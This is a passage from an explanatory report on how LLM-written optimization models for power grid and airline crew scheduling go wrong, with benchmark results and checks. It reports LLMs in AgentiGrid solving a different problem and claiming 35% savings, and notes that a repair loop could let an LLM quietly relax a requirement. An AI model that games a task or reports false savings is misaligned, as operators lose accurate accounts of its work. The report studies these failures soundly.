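In the second plan, if either line into the city fails, the other has to carry all 120 MW. The only way to prevent this is to run the expensive city plant beforehand. A model without the outage constraint produces a plan that looks 39% cheaper and causes no problems until a line fails. A planner could use the faulty model for months and believe the savings were real.

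Even the full constraint covers only one failure at a time. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, describes in *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026) how a broken wire disconnected a 400-kilovolt line. A couple of minutes later, generation in one part of the grid fell unexpectedly, and the overloads elsewhere grew.

### The "DC" network model

The flows in the example come from a simplification called DC power flow. The grid still runs on alternating current (AC), and the name refers only to a resemblance to the equations for direct-current circuits. If we ignore a line's resistance, the AC power flowing from node *i* to node *j* is

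$$P_{ij} = \frac{V_i V_j}{x_{ij}} \sin(\theta_i - \theta_j)$$

where *V* is the voltage at each end relative to its normal value, *θ* is the phase angle (the timing of the voltage wave) and *x* is the line's reactance, its opposition to alternating current. The DC model sets both voltages to 1 and replaces the sine with the angle itself:

$$P_{ij} = \frac{\theta_i - \theta_j}{x_{ij}}$$

This equation is linear, so a solver can handle it together with thousands of on-off switches. Replacing the sine introduces little error, about 0.5% at an angle difference of 10 degrees.

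Assuming fixed voltages matters much more. The DC model has no voltage limits, no energy losses in the lines and no *reactive power*, which is power that flows back and forth between pieces of equipment without delivering energy. Operators need reactive power to control voltage, and it uses line capacity. In the second plan above, the direct line carries exactly 70 MW. If it also carries 24 units of reactive power, its actual loading is √(70² + 24²) = 74, which is over the limit. If a user asks for a voltage limit and the LLM picks a DC model, the request has no effect because the model has no voltage variable. *ProOPF* removes such combinations from its training data for this reason.

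An AC check is therefore necessary even when the DC model is flawless. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid*, Chehade and Zhu had an LLM choose which lines to disconnect during a wildfire shutoff on a 118-node test grid, directly rather than by writing a model. Before fine-tuning, its plans failed an AC power flow calculation in 50% of scenarios. After training on plans that were optimal in a DC model, 6.7% still failed, and further training on AC voltage results left that rate unchanged. A failure means the calculation found no steady state for the grid, either because none exists or because the numerical method didn't reach it, so a failed plan would not necessarily have caused an outage.

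### Requests that leave the numbers out

*ProOPF* tests whether LLMs can adapt an optimal power flow (OPF) model to an operator's request. Four power-system experts prepared 121 cases from published research. The LLM writes code that modifies a standard model in MATPOWER, a toolkit for grid calculations, and the code counts as correct if the optimal cost it produces matches the experts' value. On levels 2 and 4, the request contains no numbers. The LLM has to work out which quantities change, and the test supplies their values.

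The table shows the results when the prompt included worked examples.

| Level | Typical request | Cases | GPT-5.2 | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | DeepSeek V3.2 | Gemini 3.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Raise demand at node 7 by 10% | 36 | 33.3% | 77.8% | 94.4% | 94.4% |
| 2 | Plan for a heatwave | 30 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 0% | 6.7% |
| 3 | Raise demand at node 7 by 10% and survive any single outage | 29 | 10.3% | 37.9% | 6.9% | 31.0% |
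| 4 | Plan for a heatwave and choose which lines to disconnect | 26 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All | | 121 | 14.1% | 33.9% | 29.8% | 37.2% |

*ProOPF* reports that leading LLMs score below 30% on its test and over 90% on existing ones. The scores stay below 30% only when the LLMs get no worked examples, where the best average was 26.5%, and 90% is near the top of the range on general tests. The breakdown by level is more informative. Two LLMs got 34 of the 36 explicit numerical changes right, but no LLM got more than two of the 30 level 2 cases right.

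The heatwave request describes "heatwave conditions with elevated risk of transmission line thermal sag" but doesn't mention line limits, which a power engineer would know to lower. Current heats a line, and the line sheds less of that heat on a hot day, so it can carry less current before it sags too low. Suppose the heat lowers each line's limit in the small grid from 70 to 60 MW. Before allowing for outages, the best plan then has plants 1 and 2 producing 60 MW each, for $3,000. A model that keeps the old limit still gives the $2,700 plan, which puts 70 MW on the direct line.

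The scoring on these levels may be somewhat harsh. A heatwave also raises demand for air conditioning, so an LLM that changed demand as well as the line limits could miss the reference value even though an engineer would defend the change. This is unlikely to explain all 28 failures out of 30.

Some of the failures were visible. GPT-5.2's code was usually right when it ran, but much of it didn't run, so its 33.3% on level 1 is a poor measure of silent errors. On level 3, the LLMs generally recognized the kind of change requested (60% to 72% of the time for most of them) but failed to code it. The failures on levels 2 and 4 are more worrying because *ProOPF* traces them to inference, and code that leaves the line limits unchanged can still run without an error.

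Two of the LLMs did better when the researchers gave them sample code for common OPF variants and written rules for turning descriptions into parameter changes. GPT-5.2 rose to 26.7% on level 2 and 26.9% on level 4, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet rose to about 23% on both. A smaller LLM, Qwen3-30B-A3B, reached 33.3% on level 2 after training on 12,000 examples built on the same four-level scheme. Newer LLMs may do much better. But even with the translation rules in the prompt, the LLMs tested got roughly three-quarters of the heatwave-type cases wrong, so it is safer for the operator to state the new limits in numbers.

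### Savings from answering a different question

An LLM can also go wrong when the request is explicit. *Integrating Agentic Artificial Intelligence with High-Performance Computing for Grid Planning*, from September 2026, presents AgentiGrid, a system in which an LLM changes the data in an existing grid model, such as a plant's output. It then runs a simulation, reads the results and tries again, for up to 20 rounds. The researchers tested it with four LLMs on an artificial 200-node grid that resembles part of Illinois.

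In one task, the LLMs had to cut generation costs by adjusting generator dispatch, meaning the output of the running plants. It was a trick question, since the starting plan already had the cheapest dispatch, at $27,564. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 correctly reported no improvement. GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro switched plants off instead, and reported costs of $17,398 and $17,941, savings of 36.9% and 34.9%.

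The two LLMs had solved a different unit commitment problem from the one posed. The test grid had a large amount of spare capacity on running plants, and the LLMs saved money by giving it up. The simulation checked things like voltages and line loadings, so a plan could pass as feasible without enough reserve to cover a plant failure. As with the missing reserve rule in the three-plant example, the mistake showed up as a lower cost.

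The researchers propose adding definitions of dispatch and unit commitment to the material the LLM can consult. That would probably help, but withholding the command that switches plants on and off would be a stronger safeguard. AgentiGrid already has an ordinary program that rejects invalid commands before they reach the grid data, and that program could also reject commands that fall outside the task.

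In a second task, the LLMs had to find the most critical single-line outages. All four identified the outage of the line from the nuclear plant, which raises costs by 21.6%. Three also found an outage that leaves no feasible solution, which can mean a blackout. Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed it, and all four missed a second such outage. The prompt had listed cost increases before infeasibility, and the researchers think this is why the LLMs ranked outages mainly by cost.

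The LLMs missed these outages because they tested only the lines they chose. The grid has only 246 branches (lines and transformers), and a simple loop could test every one. An LLM might help explain the results, but there is little reason to let it decide which outages to skip.

### A pipeline with 100% success

Hu and colleagues built their system specifically for unit commitment and used GPT-4 as the LLM. A domain expert describes the grid in plain text, and the LLM extracts the plants, costs, demand and rules into a record with fixed fields. A program checks the record for completeness, units and obvious contradictions, such as a minimum output above the maximum. The LLM then fills in a standard unit commitment template and writes code for the Gurobi solver. After the solver runs, the system compares the schedule with the user's specification. If any check fails, the LLM receives a diagnosis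 and can change the parameters or constraints, up to five times.

The paper reports 100% success on its test scenarios without defining success. What it presents as accuracy is the optimality gap that the solver reports when it stops:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{|z_P - z_D|}{z_P}$$

Here *z*_P is the cost of the best plan the solver has found, and *z*_D is the solver's proven lower bound on the cost. Both come from the same model, so the near-zero gaps on grids of 3 to 100 plants show that the plans were close to optimal for that model, but don't show whether the model matched the planning problem.

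Hu and colleagues also checked that every plan was feasible in the original, expert-written model. This is much better evidence, because it catches a missing constraint whenever the plan breaks it. But it doesn't catch an overly strict constraint or a wrong cost, since the resulting plan can be feasible but too expensive. Finding those errors would require calculating each plan's cost in the expert's model and comparing it with that model's optimal cost. Hu and colleagues set aside test cases for comparing costs with expert formulations, but the results they report are gaps.

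The test cases were also favourable to the system. A program generated them as variations on standard unit commitment, and the LLM worked from a standard unit commitment template. It would not be surprising if the system got nearly all of them right, but it might do worse on a local rule that the template doesn't include.

In live use there is no expert-written model to test the plan against. The plan can still be compared with the user's specification, but the value of that comparison depends on where its figures come from. If the LLM misreads a reserve requirement of 300 MW as 30 and the comparison uses the extracted record, the record, the model and the check will all contain the same wrong figure, so the check will miss the error. The repair loop could also lead the LLM to relax a requirement, as in the problem that Wu and colleagues reviewed, because it can report that some hours cannot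 meet the reserve requirement.

People are involved at two points in this pipeline, when an expert submits the scenario and when users see the schedule and its costs on a web dashboard. The paper doesn't describe anyone approving the model in between.

### Checks that grids already run

Grid operators check the scheduling model's plan with further calculations. An *AC power flow* calculation finds the voltages and flows that would result from the planned outputs and demands. *Contingency analysis* repeats this with one component removed at a time. *GridMind* (Jin, Kim and Kwon, 2025) describes the steps: remove a line, recalculate, confirm that the calculation has converged, and record the overloads, low voltages and any customers who would have to lose power.

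These checks matter because a plan can respect every limit in a published table and still be physically impossible. In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Optimize Under Constraints?*, Bernier, Ghamizi and colleagues (2026) asked small and mid-sized open LLMs to solve OPF directly, without a solver. On a 14-node grid, one 8-billion-parameter LLM kept all generators and 98.7% of voltages within their limits, but its answers satisfied the power flow equations at only 7.5% of nodes.

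The existing checks would catch many of the network errors in an LLM-written scheduling model. An AC power flow calculation would expose the 80 MW on a 70 MW line, and contingency analysis would reveal that the city depends on both of its lines. The checks are weaker on other constraints. A power flow calculation for 6 p.m. covers only that moment, so it wouldn't reveal that a plant scheduled to run then had shut down at 4 p.m. and needs eight hours before it can restart. It also wouldn't show whether a cheaper plan existed.

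Such checks need data from a separate source. If the scheduling model and the power flow calculation both take their line ratings from the same LLM-extracted file, the calculation won't catch a wrong rating.

How much checking is possible depends on the time available. Long-term planning looks years ahead, at new lines and plants, and engineers can spend weeks on a model. A day-ahead schedule leaves hours, which is enough to run the standard simulations but probably not to read a newly written model line by line. In real time, the operator has minutes. EPRI, an American power research institute, says in its *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) that control rooms typically run contingency analysis automatically, for example every 5 or 10 minutes, and that quick switching actions can outpace it.

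*ProOPF* argues for using LLMs because operators in an emergency don't have time to rewrite and debug a model by hand. But they don't have time to review a rewritten model either. If an LLM changes only a few numbers in a tested model, a person can check the changes in a minute or two, but they can't check a new set of constraints that quickly. *ProOPF* also favours modifying a standard model over writing a whole one, arguing that rewriting everything invites mistakes.

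### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

The blackout that hit mainland Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 shows what can happen when a schedule doesn't deliver enough voltage control. None of the official accounts attributes the blackout to AI, but it is relevant here because a DC model cannot represent a shortage of voltage control.

Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica, sets a minimum amount of conventional generation for each day to control voltage. Its report, *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025), explains that the operator refines these decisions during the day as its information improves. In a scheduling model, such a requirement might be a rule that a certain number of plants from a list must run. An LLM given only costs, capacities and demand would have no basis for adding it.

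According to the Government of Spain (2025), the operator scheduled ten thermal plants for voltage control on 28 April. At 8 p.m. the day before, one of them reported that it would be unavailable, and the operator did not replace it for the middle of the day. EPRI says the number of scheduled voltage-controlling units was the lowest of 2025. Shortly after midday, with voltages rising, the operator ordered another plant to start, which would have taken an hour and a half. The grid collapsed at 12:33, before the plant could start.

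ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) records three large losses of generation during the collapse, of 355, 727 and 928 MW, all within 20 seconds. Each loss pushed the voltage up further and made more plants disconnect. Automatic systems began cutting off customers, the standard remedy when generation is short, but this couldn't stop a collapse driven by high voltage.

Sources disagree on whether the operator scheduled too few plants. The government said capacity was missing because the operator had scheduled too little, the scheduled plants didn't provide what the rules required, or both. Red Eléctrica's *The SO presents its report* (2025) blames generators that disconnected improperly or did not follow the voltage rules. In a review paid for by Iberdrola and Endesa, two utilities with a stake in the answer, EPRI found it unclear whether the grid had met its own minimum. ENTSO-E's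 presentation of the final report lists many interacting causes, including ineffective voltage support from conventional plants, renewable plants that did not respond to voltage changes, and equipment that operators had to switch by hand. It does not list too few scheduled plants as a cause, and the panel assigned no liability. According to Power Magazine, the panel's simulations showed that more reactive power in reserve could have prevented the cascade.

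The evidence supports a shortage of effective voltage control but doesn't establish how much of it the schedule caused. Red Eléctrica's defence still points to a modelling problem, because the company says its daily calculations always assume that every plant meets its obligations under the rules. A plan can satisfy a correctly coded constraint that requires ten plants and still fail to protect the grid if some of them don't do what the model assumes.

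## What wrong models do in flight and crew scheduling

A model of every flight, aircraft and crew member at a large airline would be too big to solve at once, so airlines plan in stages. Each stage has its own optimization model, and the previous stage's plan is usually fixed data in it. If one model is wrong, its mistake carries over into the next stage.

### From timetable to recovery

| Stage | What it decides | Example of an error | Result |
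|---|---|---|---|
| Timetable | Which flights to operate, and when | 35 minutes between flights for an aircraft that needs 50 | Later stages plan around connections that run late every day |
| Aircraft type | Which type operates each flight | Wrong seat count | Some passengers have no seat |
| Aircraft routing | Which aircraft flies which sequence, with stops for maintenance | An inspection falls due where there is no hangar | The aircraft can't legally fly the next morning |
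| Crew pairing | Which flights a crew works between leaving its base and returning | Rest counted from landing | Rosters assign people to illegal pairings |
| Rosters | Who works each pairing | The previous week's duties left out | A pilot gets too little weekly rest |
| Recovery | How to change the plan after a disruption | Aircraft type changed but not the pilots | The crew has no licence for the aircraft |

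Some of these errors show up at the next stage. If the aircraft-type model schedules more long-haul jets than the airline has pilots for, the crew model has no feasible plan and somebody will investigate. The 35-minute connection is harder to catch because the routing and crew models can still both be solved. It also makes the faulty timetable look cheaper, because the airline can operate it with fewer aircraft.

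The stages affect each other most during recovery. Operations centres often deal with the aircraft first, then the crews and finally the passengers (Rodrigues, Turoboś and colleagues, *Disruption Management in Airline Operations*, 2025). But the best delay for an aircraft may push its crew past the maximum duty hours (de Bruin, van den Akker and colleagues, *Integrated Airline Fleet and Crew Recovery through Local Search*, 2025). De Bruin, van den Akker and colleagues developed a system with the Dutch airline KLM that changes the aircraft and crew schedules together in under 30 seconds on average. It cut the costs of delays, cancellations and missed connections by 40% compared with letting delays spread.

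An airline needs a recovery plan within a few minutes, so any LLM-written model has to be reviewed before a disruption, as it does before a grid emergency.

### Fifteen missing minutes

Suppose a crew reports for work at 17:00, flies from its base to another city and lands at 22:00. The airline releases the crew from duty at 22:30, after post-flight tasks. The crew must report for the flight home at 08:15 the next morning. Its rest is 10 hours 15 minutes if counted from landing, but 9 hours 45 minutes if counted from release.

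The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set the current duty and rest rules for US passenger airlines in *Flightcrew Member Duty and Rest Requirements* (2012). The rest section, reproduced by the Air Line Pilots Association in *14 CFR 117.25*, requires at least 10 consecutive hours of rest immediately before a flight duty period, "measured from the time the flightcrew member is released from duty." Those hours must include an opportunity for eight hours of uninterrupted sleep. Post-flight tasks count as duty, so the half hour after landing isn't rest, and the pairing falls 15 minutes short of the legal minimum.

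Flights without the required rest between them belong to the same flight duty period. Because the rest here was too short, the period that began at 17:00 is still running when the crew reports at 08:15, more than 15 hours later. The limit for two flights and a 17:00 start is 12 hours.

An LLM could easily count crew rest from landing instead of from release from duty. A request might say only that crews need ten hours of rest between duties. The timetable file lists landing times but probably not release times, which depend on how long the airline allows for post-flight work. Code that subtracts the landing time from the next report time will run without errors, but if the airline allows half an hour for that work, the code will accept pairings with as little as 9 hours 30 minutes of actual rest.

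The error would be hard to find in the pairing model itself. A standard version starts from a list of possible pairings, each with a cost, and chooses the cheapest set that covers every flight once:

$$\min \sum_{p} c_p x_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{p \text{ contains } f} x_p = 1 \text{ for every flight } f, \qquad x_p \in \{0,1\}$$

Here *c*ₚ is the cost of pairing *p*, and *x*ₚ is 1 if the airline uses it. The formula has no rest constraint because separate code applies the rest rule when it builds the list of pairings. A reviewer could therefore check the whole formula, find it correct and still miss the mistake in that code.

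With some made-up costs, the two flights in the example could have three possible pairings:

| Pairing | Cost | Rest from landing | Rest from release |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: fly out, sleep, fly the 08:15 crew's flight home | $3,600 | 10 h 15 min | 9 h 45 min |
| B: fly out, sleep, return as passengers at midday | $3,900 | No second flight to work | No second flight to work |
| C: travel out as passengers that afternoon, sleep, fly home | $4,100 | Well over 10 h | Well over 10 h |

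The faulty list contains all three, and the solver chooses A for $3,600. The correct list leaves out A, so the airline has to use B and C together for $8,000. The misreading appears to save 55%, and the solver correctly certifies that the faulty list contains no cheaper choice.

An experienced crew planner would probably see that it is much cheaper to have the crew report at 08:30 and delay the flight by 15 minutes. The pairing model can't find this solution because the timetable is fixed at that stage. The planner would have to take the problem back to the people who wrote the timetable, who will hear about it only if the model correctly rejects pairing A.

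Second-hand explanations of the rule are a risk too. RotatePilot's *14 CFR 117.25*, a web page for pilots, leaves the words about release from duty out of what it labels the regulation text, although it refers readers to the full version. A person or an LLM relying on that wording has to guess when the rest begins, and the guess can also be too strict. If the crew in the example reached its hotel at 23:00, a model that counted rest from then would not let it report until 09:00, half an hour later than the law requires. The FAA published its *Clarification of Flight, Duty, and Rest Requirements* after receiving numerous questions from people in the industry.

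### Illegal plans and expensive plans

An error in a crew-rest constraint can cause a safety problem or a commercial one, depending on its direction. A model that counts rest from landing lets a tired crew fly. If it counts from arrival at the hotel instead, the constraint is stricter than the real rule, so every plan that meets it also meets the rule, and the error only costs the airline money.

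Time zones can cause a dangerous error. The maximum flight duty period depends on when the crew starts and how many flights it works. *Table B to Part 117* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of the regulations, lists start times in acclimated time, the local time to which the crew has adjusted, but airline data often uses Coordinated Universal Time (UTC). A New York crew that starts at 05:00 in winter starts at 10:00 UTC. For two flights, the limit is 12 hours for a 05:00 start and 14 hours for a 10:00 start, so a model that looks up the UTC time allows two extra hours of duty.

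A roster model can also produce illegal plans if it lacks data from before its start date. Before a flight duty period, a pilot needs 30 consecutive hours free from duty within the past 168 hours (one week). A model that starts on the first of the month therefore needs data from the last week of the previous month. Without it, the model can schedule a pilot for a seventh or eighth day of work in a row. Similarly, a grid model without yesterday's start times can switch off a plant too early.

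Specialists' models have had similar gaps. De Bruin and colleagues report that earlier recovery models treated rest as a fixed block or covered too short a period to include it. Under European rules, the required rest depends on the length of the preceding duty. Most earlier models also covered a single aircraft type, so any pilot could fly any aircraft. That simplification may be sensible in research, but at an airline with several types, a model copied from those papers could assign pilots to aircraft they aren't licensed to fly. An LLM that has learned from such papers may well reproduce the simplification.

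Errors in the objective tend to waste money or time rather than make flights unsafe. The KLM objective adds up the costs of operating each flight with a particular aircraft, rebooking passengers who don't fit on a smaller one, cancellations, delays and missed connections. If an LLM leaves out missed connections, the solver may delay a flight with 60 connecting passengers instead of one with none. The plan would still be legal, but the airline would have to pay for hotels for stranded passengers.

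How a cost rises can matter as much as whether the model includes it. In the KLM model, the cost of a delay rises in steps. Suppose a flight costs nothing extra until it is three hours late, when the airline owes compensation. The best plan might then spread a disruption over several flights to keep each one under three hours. If the cost rose in a straight line instead, spreading the delay would save nothing, because six half-hour delays would cost the same as one three-hour delay.

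Deadheading, when crew members travel as passengers, can cause either kind of error. It counts as duty, so a model that treats it as rest produces illegal plans. But it doesn't count as a flight when the airline looks up the maximum duty period. A crew that starts at 17:00, works two flights and rides on two more has a 12-hour limit. A model that counts all four flights would apply an 11-hour limit and might use an extra crew unnecessarily.

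A legal plan can also leave no room for delays. If the crew in the example has to report at 08:30, it gets exactly the required ten hours of rest, so a 20-minute delay the evening before moves its earliest legal report time to 08:50. The morning flight then leaves late or, if nobody recalculates the rest, the crew flies illegally.

### Legality checkers

Airlines generally use a *legality checker* as well as the scheduling model to enforce crew rules. This program tests a pairing or roster against coded versions of the regulations, the union contract and the airline's own rules. For each gap between duties, it calculates the rest from the release time and the next report time, then compares it with the minimum. It also checks duty hours, flight hours and weekly rest against their limits. Planners typically run these checks before they publish a roster, and crew controllers run them again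 when delays change a crew member's hours.

A working checker would reject pairing A whatever the LLM wrote, because 9 hours 45 minutes is below the ten-hour minimum. This gives crew scheduling a considerable advantage over general business planning, where the LLM-written model may be the only written record of the rules.

The checker can still miss an error if it shares code or data with the model. If the crew system records the landing time as the release time, the checker will calculate 10 hours 15 minutes and pass the pairing. It will also pass the pairing if an LLM writes both programs and misreads the rule both times. In many crew systems, the code that builds the pairings and the code that checks the result use the same library of rules, so a mistake in the library affects both. Rodrigues and colleagues' recovery system, AIRS, enforces crew legality in its optimization model. This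 is necessary for finding usable plans, but a separate check still has to confirm that the model's rules are right.

An LLM-written model could share the airline's existing rule library. The LLM would write the objective and the rule that every flight needs a crew, and the library would check which pairings are legal, so the LLM could not misread the rest rule.

Legality checkers do little to prevent waste. They test only the pairings in the plan, not the legal ones that an overly strict model excluded, and they don't compare costs. A checker for crew rules also won't detect that an aircraft has missed its inspection or that the hotel is an hour from the airport. The regulation relies on pilots to report when they won't get eight uninterrupted hours to sleep.

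### How LLMs might do on airline problems

*ProOPF* gives a rough idea of how often LLMs get grid models wrong. There is much less evidence for airlines. Specialists designed both the KLM system and AIRS, and neither study measures how well an LLM would have written the model.

The closest result comes from a test by Li, Huang and colleagues, which included column generation tasks that LLMs usually got wrong. Column generation is a classic technique for large crew pairing problems, because an airline can have millions of possible pairings and the solver can't start with all of them. But the test had very few such tasks, and newer LLMs may do better. General benchmarks include the occasional aviation problem, such as the contradictory landing schedule that Wu and colleagues set aside. None of these tests is an airline counterpart of *ProOPF*.

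Such a test wouldn't be especially difficult to build. Researchers could give an LLM the text of a duty rule and a timetable, then compare its list of legal pairings with the list from an airline's checker. The most useful cases would fall within a few minutes of a limit, where counting from landing and counting from release give different answers. The score should separate illegal pairings that the LLM accepts from legal ones that it rejects, because only accepting illegal pairings puts anyone in danger.

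### Software that stops

Aviation software has also stopped when it could not interpret its input, in a well-known case on 28 August 2023. The UK's air traffic control provider, NATS, received a flight plan from Los Angeles to Paris that included two waypoints with the same three-letter code, one in North Dakota and one in northern France. The software that prepares flight plans for controllers had to extract the part of the route over the UK, and the duplicate code left it without a valid result. It shut down rather than pass on data that might be wrong. The backup took over, processed the same plan and shut down as well.

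Staff had to enter flight plans by hand, which was far slower, so NATS restricted traffic to keep it safe. The disruption affected more than 700,000 passengers, according to the independent review set up by the UK's Civil Aviation Authority. The software should have rejected one flight plan and processed the others, but stopping kept incorrect flight data from reaching controllers, and the failure was obvious within hours.

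An LLM-written crew model that counts rest from landing would produce no such warning, because the times in the data are all valid, the subtraction works, and the solver returns a plan. The NATS backup also shows that a second program offers little protection when it shares the first one's logic. A legality checker that uses the same rule library as the model has this weakness.

On 13 November 2026, the FAA grounded flights across the United States for about five hours. *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights* (CBS News, 2026) cites sources who said that a network update had caused a reboot, a crash and an outage. Some people suspected AI because the FAA had announced the nationwide expansion of an AI planning tool three days earlier. AI had nothing to do with the outage, according to WSOC-TV's *Expert shuts down concerns about airports using AI following recent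 airline issues* (2026).

### SMART, the FAA's planning tool

The tool is called SMART, and the FAA's *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* describes it as a planning layer that works alongside existing air traffic systems. It uses AI to analyse airline schedules, weather, airport capacity and other conditions, predicts where traffic will conflict, and recommends routes and departure times before flights leave. The FAA's chief, Bryan Bedford, expects that relatively small adjustments will prevent bottlenecks, according to OPB's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026).

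SMART went into use around Washington, D.C., on 21 September 2026, and on 10 November the FAA announced its expansion to all 22 of the country's en route control centres. According to Ryan (2026), *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*, FAA specialists in Washington analyse the system's data and forward recommendations to the national command centre in Virginia. The command centre sends them to local facilities, where management decides whether to use them. Slashdot's *FAA Expands AI Advice to Manage Air Traffic Congestion* (2026), quoting Ars Technica, says that local controllers can decide. In both accounts, the local facility can refuse a recommendation, and controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart.

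The FAA credits SMART with a part in changing the routes of 180 flights. On average, each flight was 10 minutes shorter and burned almost 80 fewer gallons of fuel. That is fewer than four flights a day over the 50 days before the announcement, too few to learn much about rare errors. In October, more than two dozen members of Congress had asked the FAA to suspend the system until it answered questions about safety evaluation, training and oversight. They also asked about a planned 90-day evaluation. If it began at launch, it would run until about 20 December, well after the FAA expanded the system. Ryan reports that the FAA's announcement didn't address the questions about testing and training.

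SMART is a poor guide to how LLM-written models would perform. The FAA describes the software, supplied by the contractor Air Space Intelligence, as predicting traffic and recommending changes, and doesn't mention an LLM writing a new optimization model for each request. The specialists review individual recommendations from a system they use every day, whereas someone approving an LLM-written crew model would approve rules that shape thousands of pairings at once.

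The two kinds of system could still affect each other. If the FAA delays the evening flight in the example by 20 minutes, the crew's release moves to 22:50 and its earliest legal report time to 08:50. The FAA's list of what SMART analyses doesn't mention crew rest, so the airline would presumably have to notice the later report time itself, using a model or checker that counts rest from the crew's release.

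## What users and experts catch by reading a model

The errors a human review catches depend on who reads the model and in what form. A crew planner who reads "rest starts when the aircraft lands" will probably object within seconds, but could miss the same error in a line of code that subtracts the landing time from the next report time.

*VeriSimpl* (2026) points out that current systems leave model verification entirely to the user. That is a lot to ask of someone who may be using an LLM because they can't write optimization models themselves.

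### Three readers

Gurobi's *A deeper look*, part of a guide to modelling with LLMs, lists three skills the work requires: business knowledge, mathematics, and solver programming. Few people have all three, so it makes sense to divide the reading of a model among people with different skills.

| Reader | Question to answer | Material to read | Possible catch in the three-plant model |
|---|---|---|---|
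| User | Is this what I meant? | The rules in plain words, and the numbers | Reserve of at most 30 MW, not at least 30 |
| Domain expert | Which rules are missing? | The request, the rules in plain words and a sample plan | Plant B has no permit to run at night |
| Modeller | Do the equations and the code match the rules? | Everything, including the code | Reserve counts plants that are off |

The weakened reserve constraint shows why users and modellers need each other. A user who sees "reserve of at least 30 MW" will approve it. A modeller can see that the formula counts plants B and C even when they are off, but may have to ask the domain expert whether that is a mistake, because some grids count idle plants that can start within minutes as a type of reserve.

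### Rules that nobody wrote down

Suppose the planner wants a schedule for 2 a.m., and plant B's noise permit forbids running the plant at night. The planner doesn't mention the permit because everyone at the company knows about it. The LLM writes a model that matches the request, and the solver returns the $2,200 plan with plant B running. The cheapest legal plan uses plant C and costs $2,250.

Any check based only on the request will pass this model. A line-by-line comparison finds no difference, because the permit appears in neither the request nor the model. A second LLM writing its own model from the same request will most likely leave out the permit too, so the two models will match. Checking more carefully doesn't help, because the missing information has to come from outside the request.

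LLMs can fill some gaps from general knowledge. In *Opt-Verifier*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini to model the largest flow that a network can carry. GPT-4o-mini left out the rule that whatever flows into an intermediate point must flow out again. When the researchers had it identify the type of problem first, it recognized a standard maximum flow problem and included the rule. This works for rules that appear in textbooks, but general knowledge doesn't cover plant B's permit, which is in a company's files.

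Domain experts are therefore most useful for checking local rules and conditions, such as permits, union agreements, a faulty valve or a hotel that is an hour from the airport. They may not recall these on demand. Gurobi warns that people leave out things they consider too obvious to define, and an expert asked "Is anything missing?" can easily do the same. Narrower questions would probably work better, such as when the expert last overrode a schedule and why, or which of five sample plans they would refuse to run.

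### Clarifying questions

Even the original three-plant request doesn't specify whether plants B and C are already running. The model treats both plants as off, since it includes the full switching cost for each. If plant C is already running, the best plan keeps it at 10 MW and costs $2,050, which is $150 less than switching on plant B. Asking the planner which plants are running would settle this.

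Ge, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Before You Optimize*, define when a request needs such questions. Let *P* be the request together with any answers so far, and let *B*(*P*) be the set of plausible ways to fill in what it leaves open. Each way *c* leads to a model with some structure *φ*(*P*, *c*). The request is complete if they all lead to the same structure:

$$|\{\phi(P, c) : c \in B(P)\}| = 1$$

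Nobody can list every plausible completion of a real request, but the definition helps to separate useful questions from unnecessary ones. A statement that a factory has 15,000 production hours available already implies an upper limit. Demand for 1,000 units is more ambiguous, because the factory might have to meet it exactly or might be allowed to deliver some of it late.

To test how well LLMs ask about missing rules, the researchers removed 178 rules from 100 complete problems. They rated 158 as important, meaning that an optimization model without the rule could be materially wrong. The LLM could question a simulated user who knew the missing rules but revealed only what the LLM asked about. Claude Opus 4.8, the best of four LLMs, uncovered all the important rules in 58.3% of runs when it asked questions in its own words. The other three did so in 47% to 50% of runs.

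How an LLM asks questions also matters. The table shows results for DeepSeek V4 Pro. A silent assumption is a hidden rule that the LLM filled in without confirming it.

| Method | All important rules found | Silent assumptions per run | Questions per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open questions | 47.2% | 0.68 | 3.2 |
| Open questions, following ORPilot's interview | 58.3% | 0.27 | 4.9 |
| Multiple choice, three options | 44.7% | 0.77 | 2.4 |
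| Multiple choice with a free-text option | 50.6% | 0.69 | 2.4 |
| InterOPT, with a free-text option | 67.5% | 0.37 | 10.0 |

InterOPT, which the researchers developed, has the LLM keep a list of unresolved gaps and aim each question at one of them. It found the most rules but asked about ten questions. Answering that many seems well worth it for a crew model that an airline will use for months, but it could be too many for a dispatcher during a storm.

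The free-text option is worth including in any such form. The simulated user needed it for 132 of 1,129 answers (12%) because none of the listed options was right. Without it, the user had to choose the closest wrong answer. In a real project, the record would then show that the user had confirmed a rule they never wanted.

LLMs also tend to stop asking questions too soon. When InterOPT used open questions, the LLM said it was ready to write the model in almost every run, and an automatic judge rated 40.6% of all runs as premature. Users shouldn't assume an LLM has enough information just because it says so.

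Results could be worse with real people, who may not always know the answer as the simulated user did. They could also be better, because the simulated user never volunteered anything, whereas a real planner might mention the noise permit while answering a question about something else. The hidden rules all came from written problems, so the test doesn't measure how often questions bring out a rule that nobody has written down.

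### A table of the numbers

If a request leaves out a number, the LLM may make one up. *SAILOR* (Sadeghi, Smith and Del Rey Fernández, 2026) presents a system that compares each number in the generated code with the request. It treats numbers that appear in the request as known and asks the user for the right value of any other number, which it treats as the LLM's guess.

The researchers tested this on 1,723 benchmark problems after hiding some of the numbers. A simulated user supplied the exact values, and the system asked between 1.4 and 5.7 questions per problem on average, depending on the benchmark. The final objective value matched the reference for 27.0% of problems on the hardest benchmark and 87.6% on the easiest. Using a weaker LLM to write the model lowered this match rate by 28 to 55 percentage points on the benchmarks where they compared the two LLMs, which suggests that the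 right numbers are of little use if the model has the wrong structure.

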